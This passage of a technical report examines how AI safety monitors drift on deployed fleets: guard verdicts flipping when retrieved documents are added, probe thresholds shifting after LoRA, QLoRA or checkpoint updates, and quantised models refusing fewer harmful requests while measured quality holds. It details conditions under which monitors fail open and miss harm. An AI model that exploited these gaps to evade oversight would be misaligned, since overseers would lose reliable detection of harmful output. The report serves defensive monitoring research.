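The harm caused by the Civil Comments shift is less certain than the shift itself. Missed toxic comments rose by 1.23 percentage points as a share of all comments, but this could be because the classifier got worse or because toxic comments became more common. The researchers had aimed for a recall of at least 85%, and the classifier still caught 84.5% of the toxic comments from 2017, so its recall may have fallen only slightly. They could see the increase in identity attacks because people had labelled the comments,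 but the operator of a fleet with private prompts would have no such labels.

### The harmful share and precision

New attacks and new users also change the harmful share, and precision with it. If π is the harmful share, r the true-positive rate and f the false-positive rate, then

precision = πr / [πr + (1 − π)f].

The effect is easier to see in odds. The odds that a flag is correct are the odds that a prompt is harmful, π/(1 − π), multiplied by r/f. Doubling the harmful share therefore roughly doubles the odds that a flag is correct. For the example monitor, r/f is 70% divided by 1%, or 70. The table applies the formula to the example fleet, with the false-positive rate always at 1%.

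| Harmful share | True-positive rate | True flags a day | False flags a day | Precision | Missed harmful prompts a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 70% | 7,000 | 199,900 | 3.4% | 3,000 |
| 0.1% | 70% | 14,000 | 199,800 | 6.5% | 6,000 |
| 0.2% | 70% | 28,000 | 199,600 | 12.3% | 12,000 |
| 1% | 70% | 140,000 | 198,000 | 41.4% | 60,000 |
| 0.2% | 35% | 14,000 | 199,600 | 6.6% | 26,000 |

The monitor is the same in the first four rows. Reviewers would be happiest with it when 1% of prompts are harmful, because two in five flags are then correct, but it also misses ten times as many harmful prompts as usual.

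The last row shows the dangerous case. A wave of attacks doubles the harmful share of traffic, and because the attacks are new, the monitor catches only half the usual fraction of harmful items. The number of flags and their precision are almost the same as on a normal day, but missed harm more than quadruples. Sandoval and Topcu (2026) explain in *Regime-Conditional Verification* that a monitor's block rate does not reveal missed harm, because harmful items that get past the monitor count as passed traffic and leave the number of blocks unchanged.

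The number of harmful prompts a monitor misses depends on the mix of harms as well as the total. Sandoval and Topcu added ten categories of harm, one at a time, to simulated traffic screened by Llama Guard 3. The share of harmful items it missed ranged from 10.5% to 40.9%, depending on the category. For example, a monitor that catches 90% of fraud requests and 50% of weapons requests catches 70% overall if the two are equally common. If weapons requests grow to four fifths of the harmful total, it catches 58%, and the example fleet misses 8,400 harmful prompts a day instead of 6,000, even though the monitor is no worse at either category. Qian and colleagues designed their test to ignore a switch between two known attack methods, because nothing new has appeared. An operator still has to watch for such switches, since the monitor may be much weaker against one of the methods.

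For the same reason, a detector's precision on a benchmark is a poor guide to its precision on a fleet. About one item in six in JailbreaksOverTime is a jailbreak, so a detector that catches 98% of them at a 1% false-positive rate has a precision of 95% there. On the example fleet, where one prompt in a thousand is harmful, the same error rates give a precision of 9%. F1 has the same problem because it is calculated partly from precision. The true-positive and false-positive rates carry over better, provided the benchmark and the fleet have similar kinds of harmful and benign prompts.

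### How retrieved text reaches a monitor

Many assistants look up documents before they answer, a design known as retrieval-augmented generation. Yang and colleagues describe one at Transurban, a toll-road operator, that works roughly as follows:

1. A customer asks a question.
2. A search component, the retriever, picks the most relevant support documents from the company's collection.
3. The language model receives those documents together with the question and writes a reply.

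A monitor can read the text at any of these points. A classifier that reads only the customer's question never receives the documents, so a change to the collection cannot affect its score. A classifier that reads the assembled prompt also receives the documents, which may be much longer than the question. A change can affect a monitor on replies in two ways, because the reply depends on the documents and the monitor may also receive them. A probe has little protection from such changes, because the backbone's activations for the question depend on any documents that come before it, and a probe that averages over all tokens includes the documents in its average.

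Suppose the company refreshes its document collection overnight, and the next morning a customer asks the same question as the day before, in the same words. The retriever may return different passages, so the model receives a different prompt. The monitor may then give a different score, even though nobody has changed the monitor, its threshold or the backbone.

### Harmless documents change verdicts

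*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) measured how much retrieved text affects guard models' verdicts. The study tested three versions of Llama Guard and both sizes of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open model, prompted to act as a guard. For each of 6,795 harmful queries, a retriever found five documents among nearly 28 million passages from English Wikipedia. Each guard then judged the query with and without the documents. Because the documents were benign and the query was the same, the verdict should not have changed.

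The researchers repeated the test with 1,569 safe queries that sound dangerous. To test the guards that check replies, they collected 54,179 answers from eight language models and kept each answer fixed while adding or removing the documents.

| What the guard judged | Verdicts that changed | Changes from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful queries | 10.9% | 72% |
| Safe queries that sound dangerous | about 14% | 33% |
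| Replies to harmful queries | 8.4% | 64% of 150 checked by hand |

Individual guards varied widely around the averages. On harmful queries, the share of changed verdicts ranged from 3% to 24%. Llama Guard 4, the newest of the three Llama versions, was the worst on these queries but the most stable of the three on replies. An operator therefore cannot use a test on queries to predict how the same guard will behave on replies.

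A single document was enough to cause most of the changes, and using ten added few more. Random Wikipedia passages also changed verdicts, sometimes more often than relevant documents did. A different retriever reduced the changes, but many remained. Length or relevance alone therefore does not seem to explain the changes, and She and colleagues did not identify the cause.

Most of the changed verdicts went from flag to pass, on both harmful and safe queries. The guard therefore misses more harm and raises fewer false alarms, as it would if its scores had shifted downward. Users would notice only the drop in false alarms. The miss rate on harmful queries rose by an average of 7.3 percentage points, which would mean 1,460 more missed prompts a day on the example fleet. If the whole effect were a shift in scores, a lower threshold could reverse it. But the experiment recorded verdicts instead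 of scores, so its results don't show how much detection a new threshold would recover.

Two simple remedies helped little. Giving the larger gpt-oss model more time to reason cut the share of changed verdicts by about 0.5 percentage points for queries and 1.5 for replies. The smaller gpt-oss model ran out of tokens before reaching a verdict in about a fifth of cases. Instructing the guards to ignore retrieved documents reduced changes for three of the five guards on queries and for all five on replies. However, for four of the five on queries, a larger proportion of the remaining changes were from right to wrong.

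### When the document collection changes

She and colleagues compared verdicts with and without documents, whereas a refresh replaces one set of documents with another. Their results still help bound the share of verdicts a refresh can change. A verdict is either "safe" or "unsafe", so if the old and new documents lead to different verdicts, exactly one of the two also differs from the verdict without documents. Suppose the old documents change a share a of the verdicts and the new ones change a share b. The refresh then changes at least |a − b| and at most a + b. If both shares are 10.9%, it changes between 0% and 21.8% of verdicts, depending on how much the retrieved text changes.

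A document collection can change a great deal in a year. In *Still Fresh?*, Kuissi, Subrahmanyan and colleagues (2026) compared versions of ten software repositories from October 2024 and October 2025, using 203 programmers' questions about LangChain, a toolkit for building applications with language models. LangChain's own repository supplied 50.9% of the supporting passages in the first version and 24.8% in the second, but the newer collection still supported all but one of the 640 facts needed to answer the questions. For a question about an error when loading PDF files, the number of relevant passages rose from 12 to 26, and most of the 26 came from other projects. An operator who checked only whether the assistant could still answer would miss that a monitor reading the passages was receiving quite different text.

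Replies change too. Ning and Li (2026), in *Same Agent, Different Answers*, asked a fixed model 400 factual questions with a small collection of web pages and again with a collection seven times as large. Language models vary their answers anyway, so Ning and Li asked each question twice per collection and subtracted the ordinary variation:

excess change = disagreement between collections − disagreement within a collection.

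The answers differed in meaning 21.1% of the time between collections and 10.9% of the time within one, a difference of about 10.25 percentage points. On 40 of the 400 questions, the model consistently gave one answer with the small collection and another with the large one. Accuracy fell by only 1.5 points, because many of the changes cancelled out or replaced one wrong answer with another. A second set of 200 questions showed a smaller effect, with five such consistent changes. Ning and Li enlarged a collection instead of updating it over time, and neither their experiment nor the one by Kuissi and colleagues included a safety monitor. Both experiments show that a monitor's input can change substantially, and the tests with Wikipedia passages show that guards react to such input.

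Each entry in the stored benign reference set includes the documents retrieved at release, so scoring the set again after a refresh will return the old scores and make it look as if nothing has changed. The operator also has to rerun the retriever on the stored questions and score the new prompts. If only the scores with new documents have changed, the refresh is responsible. On phones that search their owners' messages and files, every device has its own collection, and the operator can only run this check on made-up or donated collections.

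### Groundedness detectors

Some monitors depend on retrieved documents by design. A groundedness detector, also called a hallucination detector, checks whether the documents support the reply. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) distinguishes groundedness from factual truth, because the evidence that the system received can support a false statement.

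*The Semantic Illusion* (2025) gives a score of this kind:

S = 1 − minⱼ max_d P(document d supports sentence j).

The detector finds the retrieved document that best supports each sentence of the reply, then scores the reply by its least-supported sentence. A high score means the reply probably contains an unsupported claim.

If a retrieved passage supports the reply "Refunds take 14 days" with probability 0.95, the score is 0.05. Suppose the company changes its policy to 30 days and refreshes the collection. The best support for the same reply might fall to 0.02, which raises the score to 0.98, and the detector correctly flags an outdated answer. But the score can also rise when the policy hasn't changed. If the refresh splits a long page into several passages and the one about refunds drops to sixth place in a system that retrieves five, the best support might fall to 0.10, which raises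 the score to 0.90. The detector then flags a true reply because the passage supporting it was not retrieved.

Adding documents cannot raise this score for a fixed reply, since the best support for each sentence either stays the same or improves. The score can rise if the system always retrieves five passages, because each newly retrieved passage replaces an old one.

Other detectors look for contradictions instead of support, so their scores can improve when documents disappear. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used a faithfulness score in which higher is better. The score ranged from 0.893 to 0.902 across retrieval methods and rose to 0.978 when the model received no documents, because there was nothing to contradict. It would also improve if a faulty refresh left the index empty, so an operator who uses such a detector should count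 empty search results separately.

No one seems to have published an experiment that runs the same groundedness detector on successive versions of a document collection and measures its error rates on each. *RAG Meets Temporal Graphs* (2025) observes that most evaluations of retrieval systems build the index once and never update it. A useful test would take two dated versions of a collection and score the old replies with the old passages, the old replies with the new passages, and new replies with the new passages. Comparing the first two conditions would isolate the effect of the documents, and the third would add the effect of the changed replies. People would have to check every reply against the new passages to label it, because a reply that had support in January may have none in March. Testing a safety monitor the same way would take less labeling, since a refresh doesn't make a harmless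 question harmful.

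## Updates to the model that a probe reads

A new backbone usually changes a probe's scores even if the prompts, documents, probe and threshold stay as they were.

### How an update changes a score

A linear probe's score is w·z(x) + b, where z(x) is the model's activation vector for prompt x. If an update changes z(x) by d(x), the score changes by w·d(x), so movement at right angles to w has no effect. Suppose activations have only two coordinates, with w = (1, 0), b = 0 and a threshold of 6. A prompt at (5, 3) scores 5. It still scores 5 if an update moves it to (5, 40), but if an update moves it to (6.5, 3), it scores 6.5 and the monitor flags it.

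Shire and Kim measured both kinds of movement in the open model Mistral-7B. Brief fine-tuning on safety data moved the average activation of benign prompts about 51 units, where one unit is a standard deviation of a single coordinate. The movement along w was only about 2 units. The same amount of fine-tuning on general instructions moved the average 29 units, almost all at right angles to w. At the old threshold, the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught rose by 27 percentage points after the safety fine-tuning and by 4 after the general fine-tuning.

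An update can change how the probe ranks prompts if it shifts some prompts' scores more than others. If the scores of benign prompts rise more than those of harmful ones, or if each score shifts by its own random amount, some pairs of prompts swap order and AUROC falls.

### Fine-tuning with LoRA and QLoRA

Many companies adapt an open model to their own use with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a cheap form of fine-tuning. It leaves each large weight matrix W frozen and trains a small correction:

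W′ = W + BA.

If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, so together they hold 131,072 weights, less than 1% as many. An operator can load the trained correction, called an adapter, alongside the frozen weights or merge it permanently by adding BA to W. QLoRA saves more memory by compressing W to 4 bits per weight before training the adapter.

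Duan tested how these methods affect probes in two open chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. The four kinds of probe were meant to detect harmful requests, personal data, high-stakes situations, and requests that a model should refuse (as opposed to safe ones that only sound dangerous). Duan trained each probe on the original model, froze it, and measured its AUROC again under twelve update conditions: five kinds of compression, three LoRA adapters, the same three merged, and one QLoRA adapter. With six layers and five training runs per probe, this gave 2,520 usable combinations, or cells.

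| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression alone | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006, depending on the method | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

The 1,680 fine-tuning cells provide less broad evidence than their number suggests, because they come from only eight adapters, four for each model. Merging an adapter barely changes the arithmetic, so the merged cells nearly repeat the unmerged ones, and the five training runs of a probe resemble each other. The contrast with compression is still too large to be explained by counting similar cells separately, and Duan found it in both models.

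The comparison between LoRA and QLoRA is weaker. Duan trained LoRA adapters on general instructions, safety data and privacy data, but trained the QLoRA adapter only on safety data, so the extra damage after QLoRA may come from the data instead of the compressed weights. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) followed Duan's set-up but used the same refusal data for both methods. Across two Qwen models, ordinary probes lost 4.8 to 9.8 points of AUROC (on a scale of 0 to 100) after QLoRA and 5.1 to 9.7 after LoRA, so neither method was consistently worse.

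Duan also found that some kinds of probe go stale much more often than others. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cells for personal-data probes, 36% for harmful-request probes, 21% for high-stakes probes and 8% for refusal probes. These shares include cells where the model was compressed, which does little damage. Only 16 compressed cells had drops of that size, so even if all 16 belonged to personal-data probes, at least 82% of those probes' fine-tuned cells had one too.

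Personal-data probes may not be the most fragile everywhere, because they began with a median AUROC of 0.85, against 0.99 for the refusal probes, and one of the three LoRA adapters was trained to change how the model handles personal data. The stability of refusal probes is also in doubt. Bakker and Louizos trained their probes on XSTest, which Duan also used for refusal, and those probes lost 5 to 10 points on average. In the fine-tunes that Duan examined most closely, the median loss was 1 point or less. A few bad layers can raise the average loss without affecting the median, which may explain part of the difference.

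Duan then retrained probes on the updated activations in 42 of the cells. The new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. The backbone therefore still separated the two kinds of prompt, but along a direction the old probe no longer matched.

### Public releases that keep the ranking

Duan made the fine-tuned models for the benchmark. Shire and Kim instead compared successive checkpoints that developers had published, such as a base model and its chat version, or two releases of the same chat model. They tested 16 updates, two of them on two datasets, which gave 18 results.

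AUROC changed by at most 0.0058, and none of the probes was stale by Duan's criteria. But at a threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate, that rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 results and fell by more than half in one. The two most extreme changes both involved versions of Mistral-7B. The table applies these two changes to the example fleet.

| | Base model to chat model | Chat model v0.1 to v0.2 |
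|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.917 to 0.911 | 0.978 to 0.973 |
| False-positive rate | 1.01% to 15.12% | about 1% to about 0.055% |
| True-positive rate | 39.6% to 79.1% | 73.8% to 36.5% |
| False flags a day | 202,000 to 3,021,000 | 200,000 to 11,000 |
| Harmful prompts caught a day | 7,920 to 15,820 | 14,760 to 7,300 |
| Harmful prompts missed a day | 12,080 to 4,180 | 5,240 to 12,700 |
| Precision | 3.8% to 0.5% | 6.9% to about 40% |

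The first update, the worst case mentioned earlier, would also double the number of harmful prompts the monitor catches. The second could be mistaken for an improvement, because reviewers would have less than a tenth as many flags to read and two in five would be correct instead of one in fifteen. But the monitor would miss more than twice as many harmful prompts.

Detection also rose in all ten results where false positives at least doubled. Only one update made the monitor fail open, which is too few to estimate how common this is. That update also changed how the model handles long inputs, and Shire and Kim did not separate the effect of this change from that of the new weights.

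The average false-positive rate can also hide a change that affects one kind of prompt. When Microsoft's Phi-3-mini became Phi-3.5-mini, the rate on ordinary benign prompts rose by 17%, but the probe flagged XSTest's safe prompts, which sound dangerous, 2.2 times as often. When the base Mistral model became a chat model, the false-positive rate on those XSTest prompts rose from 5.3% to 48.0%.

### Shift and stretch

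Shire and Kim account for most of these changes with two properties of the benign scores, their mean and their standard deviation. Call these μ₀ and σ₀ before the update and μ₁ and σ₁ after it. If the update only shifts and stretches the distribution, an old score s becomes

s′ = μ₁ + (s − μ₀)σ₁/σ₀.

The monitor flags the prompt when s′ ≥ T. Rearranging this condition gives

s ≥ μ₀ + (T − μ₁)σ₀/σ₁.

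The right-hand side is the old score that the update maps to the threshold. The new false-positive rate is therefore the share of old benign scores at or above it. The update has the same effect as moving the threshold to that score and leaving the backbone unchanged.

To get a feel for the sizes, assume that benign scores follow a normal distribution. A 1% threshold then lies 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. Write m for the shift, (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ₀, and k for the stretch, σ₁/σ₀. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the new rate is

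f = 1 − Φ((2.33 − m)/k).

| Change in benign scores | New false-positive rate | False flags a day on the example fleet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 200,000 |
| Mean rises by half a standard deviation | 3.4% | 678,000 |
| Spread grows by a quarter | 3.1% | 627,000 |
| Both | 7.2% | 1,440,000 |
| Mean falls by half a standard deviation | 0.24% | 47,000 |

A rise of 1.3 standard deviations in benign scores, with no change in their spread, would be enough to produce the 15% false-positive rate in the first Mistral update. If harmful scores rise by a similar amount, AUROC hardly changes.

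The formula also implies that the same rise in scores multiplies the false-positive rate more when the threshold is stricter. A rise of half a standard deviation multiplies a 5% rate by 2.5, a 1% rate by 3.4 and a 0.1% rate by 4.8. Shire and Kim's measurements fit this pattern. Across five results, the rate grew by a factor of 2.1 to 3.2 at a 1% target and 1.6 to 1.8 at a 5% target. Shire and Kim did not test a 0.1% target, which is closer to what production systems use.

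The test used predictions recorded before the second half of the updates was scored. Across 63 combinations of update and layer, the shift-and-stretch model came within a factor of 1.5 of the real change 90.5% of the time, compared with 73.0% for a shift alone. These figures overstate how well both models predict change, because the false-positive rate barely moved in 41 of the 63 combinations (65%), and a prediction of no change would have been right in all 41. In the 22 where the rate did move, the shift-and-stretch model succeeded 17 times and a shift alone 9 times. An operator who corrects only for the change in average score would therefore often get the threshold wrong.

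The model can explain a change only after it has happened, because μ₁ and σ₁ come from running benign prompts through the new backbone. An operator can run these prompts before sending the update to any device, and the section on detecting drift without labels describes a check that uses the results.

### Why the two studies disagree

Duan found much larger losses of AUROC than Shire and Kim, even though most public updates involve far more training than a small LoRA adapter. Shire and Kim also made nine LoRA fine-tunes, with a median change in AUROC of about −0.009, compared with −0.037 in Duan's LoRA cells. The kind of update therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Shire and Kim leave the difference unexplained because the two studies used different models, data and tasks.

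The studies built their probes differently, which probably accounts for part of it. Duan trained each probe on at most about 600 prompts, used only the last token's activations, and gave all six layers equal weight in the results. Shire and Kim trained on 3,200 prompts, averaged activations over many tokens, and chose the layer and the strength of regularisation (a penalty that keeps the probe's weights small) by testing on held-out prompts.

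Their side experiments support this explanation. At layers they had not selected, AUROC fell by up to 0.106, or by up to 0.157 with weaker regularisation. When they took activations from the last position of the input, one update lowered AUROC by up to 0.048, although it had slightly raised AUROC when they averaged over tokens. They also selected the layer and regularisation separately for that version of the test, so the token position may not be the only cause of the difference.

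Operators therefore have some control over how well a probe keeps its ranking. It may help to use more training prompts, average over tokens and choose the layer well. These precautions don't protect the threshold, however. Shire and Kim took all of them, and false positives still at least doubled in more than half of their results.

### Probes carried across training stages

A developer usually turns a base model into a chat model in stages. The developer first uses supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, then trains the model on people's preferences between replies, and often also uses reinforcement learning. An operator who trains a probe on the checkpoint from one stage may want to reuse the probe on the next one.

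Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested this on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each had two successors: its developer's chat model, and a reasoning model made by distillation (training one model on another's output) using 800,000 examples curated with the larger DeepSeek-R1. Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest using the base models, applied them unchanged to the successors, and measured how far each successor had rotated the "safety direction", which runs from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one.

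The direction rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUROC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. On prompts from a separate benchmark, AUROC changed by −0.015 to +0.053.

A 30-degree rotation should weaken a linear probe only slightly if safe and unsafe prompts form two equal, round clouds. In that case, a probe at an angle θ to the best direction keeps a share cos θ of the separation between the clouds, which is 87% at 30 degrees. This would lower an AUROC of 0.90 to about 0.87. The real probes kept more of the separation than this, 88% to 98% on the distilled models. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation is at right angles to the probe's weights, where it has no effect.

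The threshold transferred less well than the ranking. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of benign but harmful-sounding prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled ones. Tsatsos's conclusion that these probes are reusable holds for their ranking, but an operator who also reused the threshold would block more harmless requests.

Several studies suggest that supervised fine-tuning causes most of the decline in a frozen probe's performance. In Shire and Kim's test of OLMo-2, a model whose developers publish every training stage, this first stage multiplied the probe's false-positive rate by 5.9, while the next two multiplied it by 1.05 and 1.06. In Tulu 3, the two later stages lowered the rate, multiplying it by 0.78 and 0.91. The large first increase in OLMo-2 could also be due to prompt format, since the base model received plain text and the fine-tuned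 model received the same prompts in a chat format.

Other kinds of probe show a similar pattern. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained probes to detect whether a model represents a prompt as a test. The probe directions were almost identical among three post-trained versions of Olmo, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.998. The base model's direction differed from theirs by about 44 degrees at 7 billion parameters and 34 degrees at 32 billion. The paper also checked some models trained from the base by reinforcement learning alone and found that their activations had barely changed from the base model's.

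Shire and Kim describe two anonymous conference submissions with similar findings. *The Base Case* found that post-training preserved rankings but shifted a threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate, and that later updates moved the threshold less than updates of the base model did. *Fighting the Drift* tracked probes through the training stages of two other models and found that most of the performance loss appeared after supervised fine-tuning. If this pattern holds, a probe trained on the first chat version should need less correction later than one trained on the base model. The second Mistral update is a reason not to rely on this, because detection fell by half even though both checkpoints were chat models.

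### A simulated collapse

Sahoo and colleagues, by contrast, report that a drift of "≈ 1°" reduces a toxicity classifier to guessing, and they recommend retraining such classifiers after every update. The arithmetic does not support their claim, and the drift they tested is artificial. If they were right, none of Tsatsos's probes could have survived.

The paper's main simulation adds independent random noise of 0.02 to each of 896 coordinates. This noise has a total length of about 0.6, compared with 1 for the original vectors. In so many dimensions, random noise is almost perpendicular to the original vector, so the angle between the old and new vectors is about arctan(0.60), or 31 degrees. A drift of 1 degree would require noise of about 0.0006 per coordinate, roughly 1/34 of the simulated amount.

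Even 31 degrees of noise does not easily explain a fall to chance. Independent noise widens the spread of the scores without moving their averages, so AUROC should decline gradually. If scores in each class follow a normal distribution, then

AUROC = Φ(d′ / √(2(1 + ρ²))),

where d′ is the original distance between the class averages in standard deviations, and ρ is the size of the added noise relative to the original spread. Sahoo and colleagues report that noise of 0.01 per coordinate lowered AUROC by less than 5% from about 0.85. Doubling the noise quadruples ρ², which by this formula should bring AUROC down to about 0.73. They report 0.50.

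Their description of the second kind of drift is even harder to reconcile with the result. It adds the same vector to every input, which shifts every score by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged, as in the five-prompt example at the start. They then rescale each vector to length 1. The scaling differs between inputs, but typically by less than 1% for a random direction in 896 dimensions, so AUROC should hardly change. Yet they report that every kind of drift they tried, including this one, reduced it to between 0.46 and 0.52.

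Real updates can move activations as far as Sahoo and colleagues' simulated noise does while barely changing how the probe ranks prompts. In Tsatsos's distilled models, the activations for individual prompts had a cosine of 0.79 to 0.96 with those in the base model, or angles of 16 to 38 degrees, but AUROC on XSTest changed by at most 0.011. The comparison with noise is rough because a few very large coordinates can dominate such cosines. The effects probably differ because noise moves each prompt's activations in their own random direction, whereas a weight update tends to move those of similar prompts together. Sahoo and colleagues caution that real updates may behave differently from their simulation.

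They also argue that chat training makes harmful content about 20% harder to separate from harmless content. But they compared a base model with 0.6 billion parameters to a chat model with 4 billion, so size could be responsible. Studies that compare models of the same size find the opposite. In all eight of Tsatsos's comparisons, new probes trained on the successors had a higher AUROC than the base models' own probes. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) found that newly trained probes for truthfulness made fewer errors on post-trained versions of OLMo-3 than on its base model, however many labels they were trained on. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), the accuracy of a probe for information given earlier in a prompt rose from 0.787 to 0.953 after supervised fine-tuning. An update that makes an old probe less accurate may therefore make it easier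 to train a good new one.

### If the backbone keeps learning

All of these experiments compare one checkpoint with another. No published test seems to follow a safety probe through a long series of small updates, such as those a backbone would receive if it learned continually from its users. The results on brief fine-tuning suggest that a probe on such a backbone would need frequent checks.

A small amount of fine-tuning can push a probe's false-positive rate far above its target. In Shire and Kim's experiments, 25 steps of fine-tuning on safety data, or about 400 examples, raised the rate at the worst-affected layer to 21 times the target. After 100 steps it was 10 times the target. General instruction data never raised it above 1.6 times the target. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the content of the data clearly mattered more than the amount. Operators therefore need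 to check the probe after even a short update to the backbone.

*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) found a similar problem after fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on small numbers of examples chosen to weaken its safety training. A frozen probe's AUROC stayed between 0.824 and 0.942, but its accuracy at the old threshold ranged from 0.848 down to 0.500, which is no better than guessing.

Small updates can also add up. Under the normal approximation, a 1% false-positive rate doubles once the average benign score has risen by 0.27 standard deviations. If each night's learning raised the average by 0.01 standard deviations, the rate would double in 27 nights, though no single night would change it by more than about 3%. If the nightly changes were equally likely to go up or down, drift of that size would typically take about two years, because random steps largely cancel out. An operator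 who compares each version only with the one before could miss the steady drift, so the comparison has to be with the scores stored at release.

Learning on the device is harder to supervise than learning on a server. When a server trains one backbone for everyone, each update creates one new configuration to check. A million phones that each learn from their owners would have a million different backbones, and a threshold that suits one may be wrong for another. Cohorts no longer help, because devices that started with the same weights diverge. Each phone would have to run the benign reference set through its own backbone, which would take 83 minutes for 5,000 prompts at one second per prompt.

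The operator can avoid the problem by training only the layers above the one the probe reads. Activations at a given layer depend only on that layer and the ones below it, so the probe's score for any fixed text stays the same. Mistral-7B has 32 layers, and Shire and Kim's probes for it used layer 12, 14 or 16, so about half the network can still be trained. If lower layers must be trained too, the operator can keep the changes in a separate LoRA adapter and run each prompt a second time with the adapter switched off to get activations for the probe. This roughly doubles the compute needed to process the prompt and is impossible once someone has merged the adapter and discarded the original weights.

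Both methods keep the probe's scores stable by shielding the probe from what the backbone has learned. If the upper layers or the adapter learn to comply with requests that the model used to refuse, the probe's score for those requests will not change. The operator would need a separate monitor on the replies to notice the new behavior.

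## Device conditions: compression, hardware and compute limits

Two phones running the same monitor with the same threshold on the same day can get different results for the same prompt. One may have a more heavily compressed model, use a different chip, or run out of time before the check finishes.

### Fewer bits per weight

A model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 GB at 16 bits per weight, more than most phones can spare. At 4 bits it takes up 3.5 GB. Quantisation saves this memory by rounding the weights to a small set of evenly spaced values. It uses a scaling factor S and a zero-point Z, as *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) explains. In the usual form, the device stores each weight w as a whole number q and converts it back to an approximate weight w′ when it runs the model:

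q = round(w/S) + Z, w′ = S(q − Z).

Four bits can represent 16 whole numbers. If a group of weights runs from −0.8 to 0.7, the step size S is 0.1, a weight of 0.34 becomes 0.3, and no error exceeds 0.05. With 8 bits, errors in the same group stay below 0.003. A single outlying weight of 7 would increase the 4-bit step size to 0.52, and the rest of the group would round to only three or four values. Two common 4-bit methods are designed to limit this loss of precision. GPTQ adjusts the weights to compensate for rounding errors, and AWQ rescales the most sensitive parts of the network before rounding. Many people who run models on their own machines instead use GGUF files, which come in versions from about 8 bits down to 2.

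### Refusals that fall while quality holds

Developers often check a compressed model's general quality first and test its safety only if something looks wrong. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested whether this shortcut works. The study covered 51 combinations of model and format: six open models of up to about 7 billion parameters at up to seven levels of GGUF precision, plus 11 AWQ or GPTQ versions. Kadadekar scored the quality of each combination by measuring the coherence of its answers and comparing them with reference texts. The safety tests covered refusal of harmful requests, jailbreaks, truthfulness and bias.

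Kadadekar called a combination a "hidden danger" if quality fell by no more than 2 percentage points while refusals fell by at least 10. Nine combinations met this definition, and a tenth narrowly missed the quality limit.

| Model | Format | Change in quality score (points) | Change in refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
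| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GGUF, 3-bit | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GGUF, 2-bit | +2.4 | −12.3 |
| Mistral-7B (near miss) | GGUF, 2-bit | −2.1 | −11.4 |

The quality gains in the first two rows are suspicious, because rounding a model's weights shouldn't improve it by 8 points. The score measures similarity to a reference text, so the gains may reflect the length or style of the output. That would be another reason not to use the score as a safety check.

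The large falls in refusals look reliable. When Kadadekar also had a judge model count refusals, the biggest changes were 57 points for AWQ and 51 for GPTQ. The smaller falls are less certain. By the judge's count, no 3-bit GGUF version changed by more than 8.2 points, so the Llama entry in that format would not have qualified.

The number of bits doesn't explain the pattern, because the 4-bit GGUF versions changed by at most 2.7 points on the judge's count, and AWQ and GPTQ also use 4 bits. The rounding method may be responsible, but Kadadekar combined earlier GGUF evaluations with newer AWQ and GPTQ runs, so software differences could also have contributed.

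Compression seems to weaken safety more in small models. In *MOMAT* (2026), quantisation raised the success rate of attacks on a 7-billion-parameter model by 3.0 to 4.4 points, while a 13-billion-parameter model became very slightly safer. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) reports the worst losses in models under 4 billion parameters, though Mistral-7B lost 9% of its refusals when quantised to 4 bits. In the same study, Llama-3.2-1B lost 14% of its refusals when pruning, which sets some weights to zero, removed a fifth of its weights.

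A probe on the compressed model may detect none of this, since quantisation alone rarely makes probes stale, as Duan found. In Kadadekar's compressed models, the activation direction associated with refusal kept a cosine similarity above 0.97 with the original. In *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, Messenger (2026) found that quantising Llama-3.1-8B to 4 bits shrank the distance between harmful and harmless prompts in its activations by only 4.4%. A compressed model can therefore still represent a request as harmful and answer it anyway.

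The monitor then has more harmful replies to catch. Suppose the backbone on the example fleet refuses 90% of the 20,000 daily harmful prompts, leaving 2,000 harmful replies. If compression cuts the refusal rate to 70%, harmful replies rise to 6,000. A monitor that catches 70% of them would let through 1,800 a day instead of 600, even though its accuracy hasn't changed.

### Compressed retrievers and different documents

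Many assistants also compress the retriever. Zhou, Zirilli and colleagues (2026), in *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It*, found that 4-bit rounding changed the top result for 33% to 46% of queries when a model worked as a retriever, but changed the top answer for 3% to 6% of inputs when the same kind of model worked as a classifier.

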